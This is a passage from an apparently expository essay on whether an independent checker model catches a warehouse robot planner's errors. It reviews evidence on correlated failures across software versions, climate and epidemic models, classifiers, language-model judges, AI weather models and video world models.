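The experiment has one task and one program per combination, so rerunning it might give somewhat different counts. The language models, though sold by different companies, probably learned from much of the same text, which makes them less independent. Two robotics firms that both have agents write their code would be less independent for the same reason.

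### A checker has no vote

Ron and colleagues present their result as favorable to N-version programming because voting reduced failures. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

The very bad program distorts this comparison too. It accounts for over half of the average of 387, and without it the average program fails on about 173 inputs. The triples' average of 131 is only a modest improvement on that. Voting is very good at outvoting one program that is often wrong alone, but it can't help when two of the three share a mistake, and the worst triples still failed on 419 inputs.

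When a planner and a checker disagree, there is no third model to show which is right, so the robot has to stop or fall back on some safe behaviour. A pair is safer than a triple in one way, because a harmful plan gets through only if both models are wrong. In Bishop's example, half of all programs are free of faults. If the faults are alike, half of all triples will contain a faulty majority, but only a quarter of pairs will consist of two faulty programs. The drawback is that the robot stops for every error that either model makes alone. Paired with a good checker, the program with 10,469 failures would do little damage, but it would stop the robot so often that little work got done.

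Suppose the planner is one of the sixteen programs with the circle mistake, and the owner picks a checker at random from the other 47. Fifteen of these, about one in three, fail on exactly the same inputs as the planner and would catch none of its errors. Another 27 never fail and would catch all of them. Only five lie in between, so picking a checker this way is more like a gamble than a steady reduction in risk. A useless checker is also hard to recognise, because it makes the same mistake as the planner and so always agrees with it.

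### Separate climate centres

Teams of scientific modellers are a closer comparison than teams of programmers in one respect, because scientific models and world models both have to match the world, while a program's right answer is defined by its specification.

Climate models are physics-based simulators that divide the atmosphere into grid cells. Individual clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas called *parameterisations*. Research centres around the world build these models, and different centres use similar parameterisations. Some models also share large parts of their code, and some centres contribute more than one version of the same model to international comparisons.

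In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. The groups matched many of the known family relationships between the models. Models resembled each other strongly if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

Two accurate models can produce similar output even if their errors are unrelated, so Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared errors directly. For 24 models and 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and temperature, they subtracted the observed averages for 1979 to 1999 from the simulated ones to get a set of error maps for each model. The models' maps had a lot in common. For rainfall, even the error map least like the average across all models correlated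 with it at 0.52.

To turn such correlations into an effective number of models, they used the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between models:

M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This equals 24 if the models' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. It came out between three and four.

Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average error, to see what else the models shared. The effective number of models rose to about 7.5, or about 9 by a second method. They emphasise these figures, which suit the question of how much each model adds to the others. For a checker, the earlier, lower figure is the relevant one because it includes the errors all the models share.

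The averaging formula used earlier would put the effective number even lower than "three or four". If all pairs of the 24 models were equally correlated, the eigenvalue formula would give three or four at a correlation of about 0.5, while the averaging formula would give about two.

Shared origins explain only some of the similarity between models' errors. After Pennell and Reichler removed the average error, nine pairs of models still had significantly similar errors, and the models in these pairs came from the same centre or shared code. But Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across the whole collection, and estimated that another model of the same general kind would add only 1 to 1.5% new information, compared with 4.2% for an independent one. Checking that two models share no code therefore excludes the worst pairs, but doesn't show that the remaining ones err independently.

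These are errors in averages over two decades rather than wrong decisions in particular situations, so an effective number of climate models can't be used to estimate how many harmful plans a robot's checker would miss. More generally, teams that represent the same processes with similar approximations get similar errors, even on different continents. This also applies to robot simulators, which need approximations too, for instance for friction and contact.

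### Separate epidemic forecasters

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub is closer to a robot's situation because its models made short-range predictions from a shared stream of incoming data. The Hub collected forecasts from many research groups and combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined how much combining the forecasts had helped.

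Dudley and Eisenberg measured each error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the latest observed value. For COVID deaths between April 2020 and November 2021, the middle-ranking model of 28 was 13% better than the naive forecast, the best was 33% better, and the combined forecast was 34% better. They calculated that 28 models each only 5% better than the naive forecast would together have been 97% better if their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated.

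That figure is too high because Dudley and Eisenberg divided the error itself by 28. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, but divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The corrected improvement is about 82%, still far above the 34% observed.

Correlated errors alone can explain almost all of the gap. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of a set of models that forecast weekly cases. At that correlation, 28 models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and combining 28 models of middling accuracy should give an improvement of about 32%. This is close to the observed 34%, but partly by luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the 34% comes from forecasts of deaths. Some of the gap must also come from biases that most of the models shared.

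The groups belonged to different institutions and used a range of methods, including epidemic equations, statistical trend models and neural networks. But nearly all of them used the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few added other data, such as people's movements or traces of the virus in wastewater. If a state reports a week's deaths late, a new team with a new method will still start from the wrong number. Similarly, if a checker from another company gets the planner's camera image and reads it the same way, it will also wrongly treat the doorway as empty.

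Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into three clusters. Correlations averaged 0.82 within a cluster and were much weaker, sometimes negative, between clusters. Some of this contrast may arise because different pairs of models overlapped in different periods. Still, it suggests that a buyer who wants a second opinion would do better to look at past errors than at the name of the institution.

### What another team removes

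Using a separate team is a very good safeguard against slips, because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same slip in a place that affects the results for the same inputs. One of Knight and Leveson's students typed the wrong index in a call with six arguments, which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to assign a value on one path through a function, which caused 607 failures.

Separate teams also avoid many of each other's misreadings of a specification. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs under good quality control. All the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification, but five of them each occurred in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the unclear passages differently. Two more faults each occurred in two programs.

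The remaining mistakes are those the teams have a common reason to make. Testing tends to raise their share of the faults that are left. In another reactor experiment reviewed by Bishop, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson suggested a similar explanation for their result, that compilers and tests catch idiosyncratic errors more easily than typical human misconceptions.

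If the owner's specification leaves glass off the list of obstacles, both teams can follow it flawlessly and still deliver models that omit the glass door. Giving the teams different specifications might help, and some experiments tried this, but Bishop doubts its value for routine use. The two specifications may turn out not to describe the same task, and if the same author writes both, both could omit glass.

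A second team still reduces failures. Bloomfield and colleagues read the software experiments as showing that diverse programs fail ten to a hundred times less often on average than single ones. The Virginia–Irvine pairs fall inside that range, with the checker reducing the planner's undetected failures about fortyfold. Gains from majority voting are more mixed. Knight and Leveson's average triple failed about 17 times less often than their average program. Bishop's review gives a factor of 13 for a flight-control experiment but only 4 for the NASA programs, and the coding agents' programs improved by a factor of 3. All these gains are well short of what independent failures would have given. With independence, Knight and Leveson's triples would have failed on about one input in a million, but they failed on about 40.

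The programs in these experiments received their radar points as numbers that were correct and complete by definition, so none of them had to detect an echo that the radar had missed. The tenfold to hundredfold gains therefore apply to mistakes in computing what follows from a given situation. If a pane of glass is missing from both models' state estimates, the software experiments give a robot builder no reason to expect any gain.

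## Does a new random seed or a different architecture change which errors a learned model makes?

The two easiest checkers for the warehouse owner to make are a copy of the planner's network retrained from a new random seed and a model with another published architecture. The first takes one changed line of code and some computer time, and the second takes little more, while hiring a second team takes months. Both checkers use the planner's training data, which limits how much their errors can differ from the planner's.

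### What the data leave open

Training a neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, with the examples in random order. Many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, and the seed determines which one training reaches. Models trained with different seeds therefore give similar answers where the data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere.

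Suppose every glass door in the robot's training images has both a metal handle and a faint reflection. One training run may produce a network that relies on the handle, while another may produce one that relies on the reflection. On a door without a handle, only the first network fails.

A network's architecture affects which patterns it learns easily. A convolutional network starts with small neighbouring patches of an image and combines them layer by layer, while a transformer can compare distant patches in its first layer. The transformer might therefore learn more easily to use a reflection that stretches across a whole pane of glass.

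Neither a new seed nor a different architecture adds anything to the training data. If the images contain no glass doors, every network has to go by whatever looks most similar, usually an open doorway. If the people who labelled the images marked glass doorways as free floor, a network trained from a new seed will learn the same mistake, and one with a better architecture may learn it more reliably. In the terms used earlier, networks that differ only in seed are draws from one process, so on average two of them fail together at least as often as independent models would. Two architectures have separate difficulty functions, but these differ only on cases that are hard because of the architecture rather than the data.

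### A ranking from image classifiers

In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested whether changes such as a new seed or architecture affect which errors a classifier makes. They compared 82 classifiers, which are now old, with the same base model, a convolutional network called ResNet-50. They grouped the comparisons by how the second model differed from the base model: only in its seed, or in its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), architecture, training objective, or dataset. Fifty of the models had accuracies between 74% and 78%.

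If two such models made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 36% of the photographs, but the observed figures were much lower. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and error inconsistencies.

| What differs from the base model | Models | Error inconsistency | φ | Base model's errors that the other model also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
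| Seed | 1 | 8.5% | 0.8 | 83% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11% | 0.7–0.8 | 80–84% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10–15% | 0.6–0.7 | 70–79% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12–13% | 0.6–0.7 | 75–78% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12–23% | 0.4–0.6 | 53–71% |
| Independent errors, for comparison | | 36% | 0 | 24% |

A new seed gets about a quarter of the way from identical failures to independent ones, and a new architecture between 29% and 41% of the way. If the base model were the planner, a checker with a new seed would be right on only one in six of the photographs that the planner got wrong. For a checker with another architecture, it would be between one in five and three in ten. Even the most different model, ALIGN, repeated more than twice as many of the base model's errors as an independent model would have. (A check that compared labels would do somewhat better, since these figures ignore differences between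 wrong labels.)

ALIGN learned from a separate collection of web images with text. It was 75.5% accurate, slightly worse than the base model's 76.5%, but combining the two models' outputs gave 83.4%. Combining the base model with a copy trained from a second random seed gave only 77.3%.

The models also differed in which photographs they got right. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature. When only the architecture changed, the two models still had different strengths, but these weren't concentrated in particular classes of object. The dangerous cases in the warehouse are all of one kind, so an architecture that corrects errors on scattered photographs and makes new ones on others may leave glass doors about as hard as before.

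The ranking is seriously confounded because, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out, the models whose errors differed most tended to change both the objective and the dataset. SimCLR, which used a different objective on the same ImageNet photographs, had an error inconsistency of 12.8%. A transformer that kept the ordinary objective but was trained on a larger version of ImageNet had 12.5%. Both figures are within the range for models that changed only the architecture. The only three models above that range, at 17%, 21% and 23%, changed both the objective and the data, so we can't tell from this study how much of ALIGN's advantage came from its data. The order of architecture and objective is also uncertain, because only two models were used to measure the effect of the objective, and one transformer that changed only the architecture had a higher error inconsistency than both.

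The classifiers chose one of a thousand labels and were wrong about a quarter of the time. A robot's checker makes a different kind of decision and ideally fails far less often. The rows may fall in the same order for a checker, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

### Seeds and architectures in language models

More recent language-model studies also found the seed to be among the least effective sources of diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to a group of judges increased the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

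Both judges were fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, so they shared all of its original training and the seed affected only the fine-tuning. The correlation between their errors was still only half the 0.8 for image classifiers, though the shared training might have been expected to make it higher. A likely reason is that judges of this type picked the right one of two answers only about 62% of the time. Many of their errors were probably near-random guesses, which any small change can reverse.

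Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at architecture and provider across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. A shared base architecture added about 8 percentage points to this rate, and a shared company added about 7. Language models with the same architecture often share training data or even starting weights, so the 8 points probably overstate the effect of architecture alone.

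Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two models make different errors. On a second set of questions, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### Ten weather models that learned from the same past

The best evidence on learned world models themselves comes from weather forecasting. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a preprint mainly from an energy trader's AI lab, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different architectures. The models had learned mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European weather centre ECMWF. The team started all ten from the same ERA5 maps on 30 dates and also scored their forecasts against ERA5.

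For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, the average correlation between two models' error maps was 0.51 after one day, 0.60 after seven and 0.57 after fifteen. By the averaging formula, the ten models were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones after one day and 1.6 after seven.

Garg and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to chaos in the atmosphere. Small errors in these forecasts doubled roughly every two days. If no model could have predicted a storm's path, all ten will get it wrong, and a different architecture won't help. This explains the correlation well at day seven but less well at day one, when small errors have had little time to grow and the correlation is already 0.51. The study can't separate the effect of unpredictability from that of shared training data, because it includes no physics-based models and the AI models' training data overlap so much.

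Scoring the models against ERA5, which was also their training data, creates a bias in the other direction as well, because any mistake they learned from ERA5 counted as correct. Their errors might be more alike if measured against the real weather.

A warehouse one second from now is far more predictable than the weather next week, so a robot's two world models should share fewer unavoidable errors than two weather models do. The effects of shared data carry over more directly from weather models to robots.

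For features smaller than about 800 km, models from the same architectural family had more similar amounts of error than models from different families, but family made hardly any difference for the largest waves in the atmosphere. This comparison measured how much error each model had at each scale, not where on the map the errors fell, so it doesn't show that mixing families makes failures coincide less often.

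The training objective had a more visible effect. Most of the models learned by minimising squared error, which favours smoothing out details that are hard to predict. The winds they forecast typically lost 5–15% of their energy over fifteen days, while those from FourCastNet 3, which had a different objective, gained energy. Garg and colleagues also cite an experiment that changed only the objective of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. The change reduced the size of the smallest features GraphCast could predict realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km.

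A checker is most valuable in unusual situations, and in some of those the weather models all erred in the same direction. Five days ahead, all the models underestimated the cold of the February 2021 Texas freeze. Their forecasts fell short by another 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of cold. They underestimated heat less severely in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, where one model's shortfall barely grew with the heat and the largest increase was 0.28 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of heat. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) compared GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, a transformer, in four American heat waves. Both often predicted temperatures that were too low, though in one comparison they were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

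A comparison of weather services' AI models also suggests that training data matters. In *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), six centres contributed AI models, most of which drifted colder over a ten-day forecast. Five of the six had been trained on ERA5. Three of those five followed GraphCast's design, and the other two had their own. The exception to the drift was the German model, which was a graph neural network like most of the others but had been trained on a different dataset. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues treat the data only as a possible explanation, and the German model also differed in its grid and training method.

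### Video models with the same blind spot

No one seems to have published how often two robot world models that predict video, or two learned dynamics models for robots, fail on the same cases. Benchmarks from 2026 do show that models of different designs fail in the same ways.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical images with opposite futures. In one image, for example, a box rests a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table, and in the other a few millimetres past it. A model solves a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly, so random guessing would solve 25%. The best model solved 18.3%, averaged over real and simulated scenes, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The models usually predicted the same outcome for both images.

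The 11 models included general video generators, models built for physical prediction and models built for robots. Size and specialised training made little difference. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super solved 13.7% of pairs and the smaller version solved 10.7%. A version of the Wan model tuned for reasoning scored the same as the original.

Two models that ignore the same information don't necessarily fail on the same cases. If both ignore the box's exact position and always predict that it will stay on the table, they fail together. If one always predicts a fall instead, they never fail together, like the reactor programs with opposite faults. However, a checker that always predicts a fall would reject every safe plan for such a box.

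Changing the kind of prediction helped far more than changing the video model. On the real scenes, the best video model solved 31% of pairs. A model that looked at the same image and answered in words solved 87%, and an agent that wrote code to measure the objects' positions solved 93%. The image therefore contained the information the video models missed, which is encouraging for a warehouse that wants to keep its camera. However, the better systems also had different training data, so the gain isn't due to their design alone.

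Two other benchmarks found a similar mix of shared and model-specific failures. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) found that objects moving without a cause and objects responding wrongly to contact were each among the three most common errors for eight of nine video models. The other errors varied more between models. One model often duplicated objects, and another often changed their identity. These error profiles are based on only ten cases per model. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested whether models keep track of objects that go out of view, and found a failure common to all 23 models. How convincing a model's images looked did not predict whether a hidden object would reappear in the right state.

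### Do strong models become alike?

One proposed explanation for such similarities, often called the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they get better at modelling it, whatever their architecture. If similar representations lead to similar errors, a checker from another lab will become less useful as both labs' models improve.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models shared more of their errors, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. They suggest that similar internal representations could be the reason. Hossain and colleagues tested three of the strongest commercial judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At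 that rate, one of these judges would repeat about 60% of another's errors. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three weather models with different architectures built up their forecasts from layer to layer in partly similar ways.

But accurate models can make the same errors even if they work differently. As models improve, they solve the easy cases first, so their remaining errors are concentrated on cases that are hard for all models. Wrong reference answers also create shared errors, because they make every good model's correct answers count as mistakes. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, two otherwise independent judges as accurate as those in Hossain and colleagues' study would show a correlation of about 0.2, which is well below 0.56 but not negligible. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for weaker judges,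 and this hardly changed the result, but strong judges may find different items hard. They say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause of the correlation.

Strong models also have not all converged to the same degree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined language models' forecasts of world events. Many of the leading models made highly correlated predictions, but Grok 4's predictions were less correlated, and it contributed disproportionately to the best combinations.

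Hossain and colleagues found even less overlap between the errors of strong and weak judges, with an average correlation of 0.07. Correlations tend to be low when failure rates differ, as with the careless checker earlier, but here a weaker judge would also repeat fewer of a strong judge's errors, roughly 43% compared with 50–60% for another strong judge. However, it would object to about a third of the strong judge's correct decisions.

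Similar representations may not be a good sign of similar errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a standard measure of the similarity between two networks' internal representations with how often the networks got the same photographs right and wrong. The two measures were poorly correlated across six comparisons with ResNet-50. An owner therefore has to test a new architecture on glass doors directly to know whether it also misses them.

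## When does different training data change a model's errors?

The owner can also keep the planner's camera and network design but train the checker on different data. Unlike with a new seed or architecture, the checker can then learn from examples of things the planner has never seen. The data can differ in four ways, and each removes different errors.

| How the checker's data differ | Warehouse example | Errors this can remove | Errors that stay |
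|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same source | Another month of recordings from the same robots | Those due to events the planner's recordings missed by chance | Those due to anything the robots never record |
| Different collection process | Recordings from offices with glass partitions | Those due to situations that warehouses lack | Those due to anything that neither process records |
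| Same recordings, different labels | The same images, labelled by where robots got through | Those the planner learned from wrong labels | Those due to situations missing from the recordings |
| Separate datasets with the same gap | Recordings from another warehouse without glass doors | Some, but none at glass doors | Every error the gap causes |

A gap shared by two datasets is easy to overlook. For example, both may lack glass doors even though they come from different companies, cities and cameras and have no images in common.

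### Two fleets and an icy road

Suppose an event happens on average once in 100,000 km of driving, and two fleets log 50,000 km each. Each log contains half an event on average, so the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the fleets drive independently in the same mix of conditions, the chance that both logs lack the event is 0.61², or 37%.

If the event happens only on ice and both fleets drive only in fair weather, the chance that both logs lack the event is 100%, even if each fleet logs 50 million km.

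| Planner's data | Checker's data | Planner's data lack the event | Both lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 km in all weathers | The same log | 61% | 61% |
| 50,000 km in all weathers | A separate log of 50,000 km | 61% | 37% |
| Both logs pooled | Both logs pooled | 37% | 37% |
| 50,000 km in fair weather | 50,000 km in fair weather | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 km in fair weather | 50,000 km in all weathers | 100% | 61% |
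| 50,000 km in fair weather | 50,000 km with ten times the usual ice | 100% | 0.7% |

The two fair-weather fleets have the same *selection rule*, meaning whatever determines which situations enter a dataset. Different data help most when they include situations that a shared selection rule would otherwise keep out of both datasets, such as a winter in northern Sweden rather than another thousand sunny days.

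Selection rules are hard to notice when they follow from sensible precautions. Safety drivers take over before a collision, so the logs of every company that uses them lack the seconds in which the car would have crashed. Operators also don't deliberately drive warehouse robots into glass, so recordings from a hundred warehouses may show thousands of glass doors and hardly any robot touching one.

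If both models train on all 100,000 km, the chance that neither has seen the event is still 37%, but each model is more likely to have seen it than if it had trained on half the data. So when missing events are the only problem, splitting one source between planner and checker has no advantage over training both models on all of it.

These percentages are based on the assumption that a model handles an event correctly if its data contain that event, and incorrectly otherwise. Real models sometimes handle events that are missing from their data, and they often need far more than one example to learn an event.

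### Experiments that varied the sharing

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on one shared sample of people with models trained on separate, equally large samples of different people from the same source. For each dataset, such as 1,000 German credit contracts or a large US census survey, they trained two or three models each way. They then counted how often all the models were wrong about the same person, and divided this by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the fleet example, this ratio would be 0.61/0.37, or about 1.6, for a shared log and 1 for separate logs.

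Training models on the same sample usually raised the ratio, across three datasets and four types of model. It hardly changed the models' individual error rates, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown the difference. In some cases, models trained on separate samples shared as many failures as those trained on the same sample, or more. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source have similar contents. A company that already has millions of kilometres of driving data should therefore expect a fresh sample from the same source to reduce shared failures only slightly.

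These were simple models of tabular data, and each predicted a different outcome, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. A planner and a checker predict the same outcome, often from the same kind of label, so they have more ways to share an error. The effect probably has the same direction in robots, but its size may differ.

Splitting a dataset between networks also leaves each one with less training data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which ensembles of deep networks were no more accurate than one network trained on the whole dataset when each network in the ensemble was trained on only part of it. This fits the fleet arithmetic, because the data each network loses is mostly similar to the data it keeps.

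*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measured how strongly errors correlate between models trained on the same dataset. For Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and three fairly different methods had correlations above 0.7. With 2,000 small photographs, two convolutional networks made similar errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other types of model. So models trained on the same data don't necessarily make the same errors, at least when the models are weak. The study had no comparison group trained on other data, so it can't show how much of the correlation came from sharing data.

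In a second experiment, which is more useful to a robot builder, Li, Sarna and Lin trained eight models on the house prices, each without one of the eight inputs. The four models trained without the age of the housing, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households made strongly correlated errors. These four models still had location and income, the most informative inputs. Taking information away from a checker makes its errors differ from the planner's only if the planner relies on that information.

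Data collected differently look more promising, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the image-and-text model CLIP did better on human-made objects because its training images were collected independently of ImageNet and by a very different method. If they are right, other data can change which kinds of objects a model gets wrong, which would help in a warehouse with glass doors. But CLIP also had a different training objective, which might explain the advantage instead.

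### When the encoder is shared

Many teams start from an *encoder*, a network already trained to turn images into lists of numbers, and train a smaller network on top of it with their own data. Two companies with entirely separate recordings can therefore build models that share much of their training, because both started from the same encoder.

Suppose an encoder turns a closed glass doorway and an open one into the same numbers. If both companies freeze the encoder, meaning they leave it unchanged during training, every network they build on it must treat the two doorways alike, no matter how many recordings of glass doors it trains on. *Fine-tuning*, which also adjusts the encoder, can recover the distinction if the image contains it.

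Bommasani and colleagues tested shared encoders on photographs of celebrities, with one model trained to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built some pairs on a frozen CLIP encoder, fine-tuned CLIP for others, and trained the rest from scratch. Frozen encoders led to more shared failures than fine-tuned ones, relative to the number expected if the models failed independently. This is consistent with the argument above, and a similar test with a language encoder gave the same result.

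But the models trained from scratch shared the most failures, although they had no encoder in common. All the models had learned from the same celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much larger training collection kept the models built on CLIP from picking up the quirks of those photographs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the study as support for the idea that shared components cause shared failures, but the CLIP result supports only a weaker version of that idea, because a shared encoder can reduce shared errors when the alternative is to train both models only on the same small dataset.

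A study of physical prediction instead varied the encoders and kept the labelled data the same. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) froze two encoders trained on video and one trained on still images, and added to each a small network trained on the same 8,005 simulated scenes. Each model then received the first 1.5 seconds of 1,200 other scenes and predicted whether two marked objects would touch.

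On average, two models both failed on 41% of the scenes that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 18%, given the models' accuracies of 67–73%. If one of these models were the planner and another the checker, the checker would repeat nearly 60% of the planner's errors, compared with about 30% if their errors were independent. People were about as accurate as the best model, but by the same calculation they would repeat only about 40% of a model's errors.

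People learned about falling objects from different experience than the models did, but they also differ from the models in everything else. Li, Zheng and colleagues do not attribute the models' shared errors to any single cause, whether training data, objective, architecture or the added network. Some of the overlap must also come from scenes that are hard for any model, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises this caution about comparisons of this kind in general.

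Some pairs of models also differ much more than the average. On one arrangement of dominoes, the still-image model was right 95% of the time and one of the video models 43%. Someone choosing a checker for falling dominoes would learn more from that comparison than from the overall overlap.

### Web video and generated video

Web videos show scenes that somebody thought were worth filming and uploading. If a planner and a checker both start from models trained on web video, their data share this selection rule even if no clip appears in both collections. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless result of such a rule. When given a video of a red pool table, Google's Lumiere model immediately turned the table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. A second collection gathered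 from the web would probably have mostly green tables too.

*PhyWorldBench* (2025), a test of text-to-video models, attributes the models' physics mistakes partly to their training data. Large web collections such as WebVid and Panda70M consist mostly of everyday scenes, with few complicated interactions between several objects. The language models that write the captions also routinely leave out fine physical detail. The paper attributes the mistakes to the models' architecture as well, so it doesn't establish that better data would be enough to fix them.

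A model may train on many videos of falling objects and still not learn to predict which objects will fall. In the test with nearly identical images described earlier, Luo and colleagues found that the video models predicted the same outcome for both images in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones, counting only videos with a clear outcome. When they put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7% of pairs. So that model could usually generate the correct outcome when told what it was, but usually failed to predict it unaided. Every model also did better on real scenes than on simulated ones, by 7 to 26 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar visual cues to the outcome. Two models that learned those cues from similar videos may both make errors when the cues are misleading.

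This problem also occurs in scenes with robots. *What-If World* (2026) tested video models on pairs of such scenes that should have ended differently. In the physics comparisons, most failures came from models generating the same outcome for both scenes.

*CRONOS* (2026) found more variety in models' errors. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super rarely broke the laws of physics, but objects changed their appearance in 45–55% of its videos of falls and collisions. HunyuanVideo-1.5 kept its backgrounds stable, but the motion was wrong in up to 88% of videos. A change of colour might not affect a checker that only compares where objects end up, so two models with these different weaknesses could make a better pair than their overall scores suggest.

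The owner wants to know which individual tests two models both fail, but the scores published for two physics benchmarks don't show this. The Physics-IQ benchmark (Motamed and colleagues) has 66 filmed experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. The best of eight models scored 29.5 out of 100. The published results are averages over categories such as fluids and optics, so two models with the same average for fluids may fail on the same experiments or on different ones. The overall scores in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) have the same limitation. The best of eight models reached 57.76 out of 100 on this newer test, which uses its own scale.

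A company that lacks recordings of collisions can generate them with a simulator or a video model, but if the planner's and checker's teams use the same generator, both models can learn its mistakes. *Physion-Eval* (2026) found that generated videos were least realistic in scenes with contact and irreversible change. In one scene, a dropped plate stayed in one piece. If both teams trained on such videos, the planner and the checker could both predict that glass won't break in a collision.

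### Different labels for the same recordings

Sometimes the recordings contain the glass door but the labels are wrong. People asked to outline the visible floor in each image will probably include the floor behind the glass. A second group given the same instructions will probably do the same, so the two sets of labels will differ mainly in careless slips. Labels can instead record where robots got through, which doesn't depend on how the image looks. A checker trained on those labels could learn, even from identical images, that some doorways with visible floor behind them are closed. However, these labels don't cover doorways that no robot has tried.

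Pooling the planner's and checker's training data helps when one set is missing events, but it is a poor remedy for wrong labels. Suppose the planner's data contain 900 glass doorways marked as free floor, while the checker's contain 100 marked as obstacles. If both models train on the pooled data, nine in ten of the doorway labels are wrong, and both models will probably predict free floor where there is glass. If the data stay separate, the checker trains only on the correct labels.

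Mistakes in a test can also look like failures that models share. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 test videos of Physics-IQ and found unclear prompts in 69 of them. Some prompts were factually wrong, and others described past events as if they were still to come. Every model would fail such a test, whatever its training data. In 59 videos, including 20 with unclear prompts, the scoring counted movement unrelated to the experiment as part of the right answer. Correcting these problems changed the ranking of six models considerably, and the top model fell to third. Rädsch and colleagues also introduced a score for each video, which lets researchers compare two models' failures case by case.

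### The price of less relevant data

A checker trained in office buildings was trained on many examples of glass doors but few of racks and forklifts, so it may reject many safe plans. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 plans a day, and the planner fails to detect the one that would do harm.

| Checker's training data | Harmful plans caught | Safe plans rejected | Accidents per day | Needless stops per day |
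|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse's own recordings | 30% | 1% | 0.7 | 10 |
| Recordings from offices | 60% | 5% | 0.4 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, the office-trained checker prevents 0.3 more accidents a day but causes 40 more stops, or about 133 extra stops per accident prevented. If each stop takes 30 seconds, that is a little over an hour of lost work per accident prevented, which most owners would accept. On a motorway, the extra stops could do more harm than good, because 133 needless emergency stops might cause more than one crash.

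Experiments with image classifiers show that a less accurate model can improve a more accurate one if their training was different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a classifier that was 80.9% accurate with ALIGN, which was 75.5% accurate, and the pair reached 84.9%. But adding ALIGN to a third model, which was 82.9% accurate and had also been trained on a collection much larger than ImageNet, gave only 83.2%. These figures overstate how much a checker would help a robot. When two classifiers disagree, the combined answer usually follows the more confident one, so a low-confidence wrong answer usually does no harm. A low-confidence veto from a checker still stops the robot unless the owner sets a confidence threshold.

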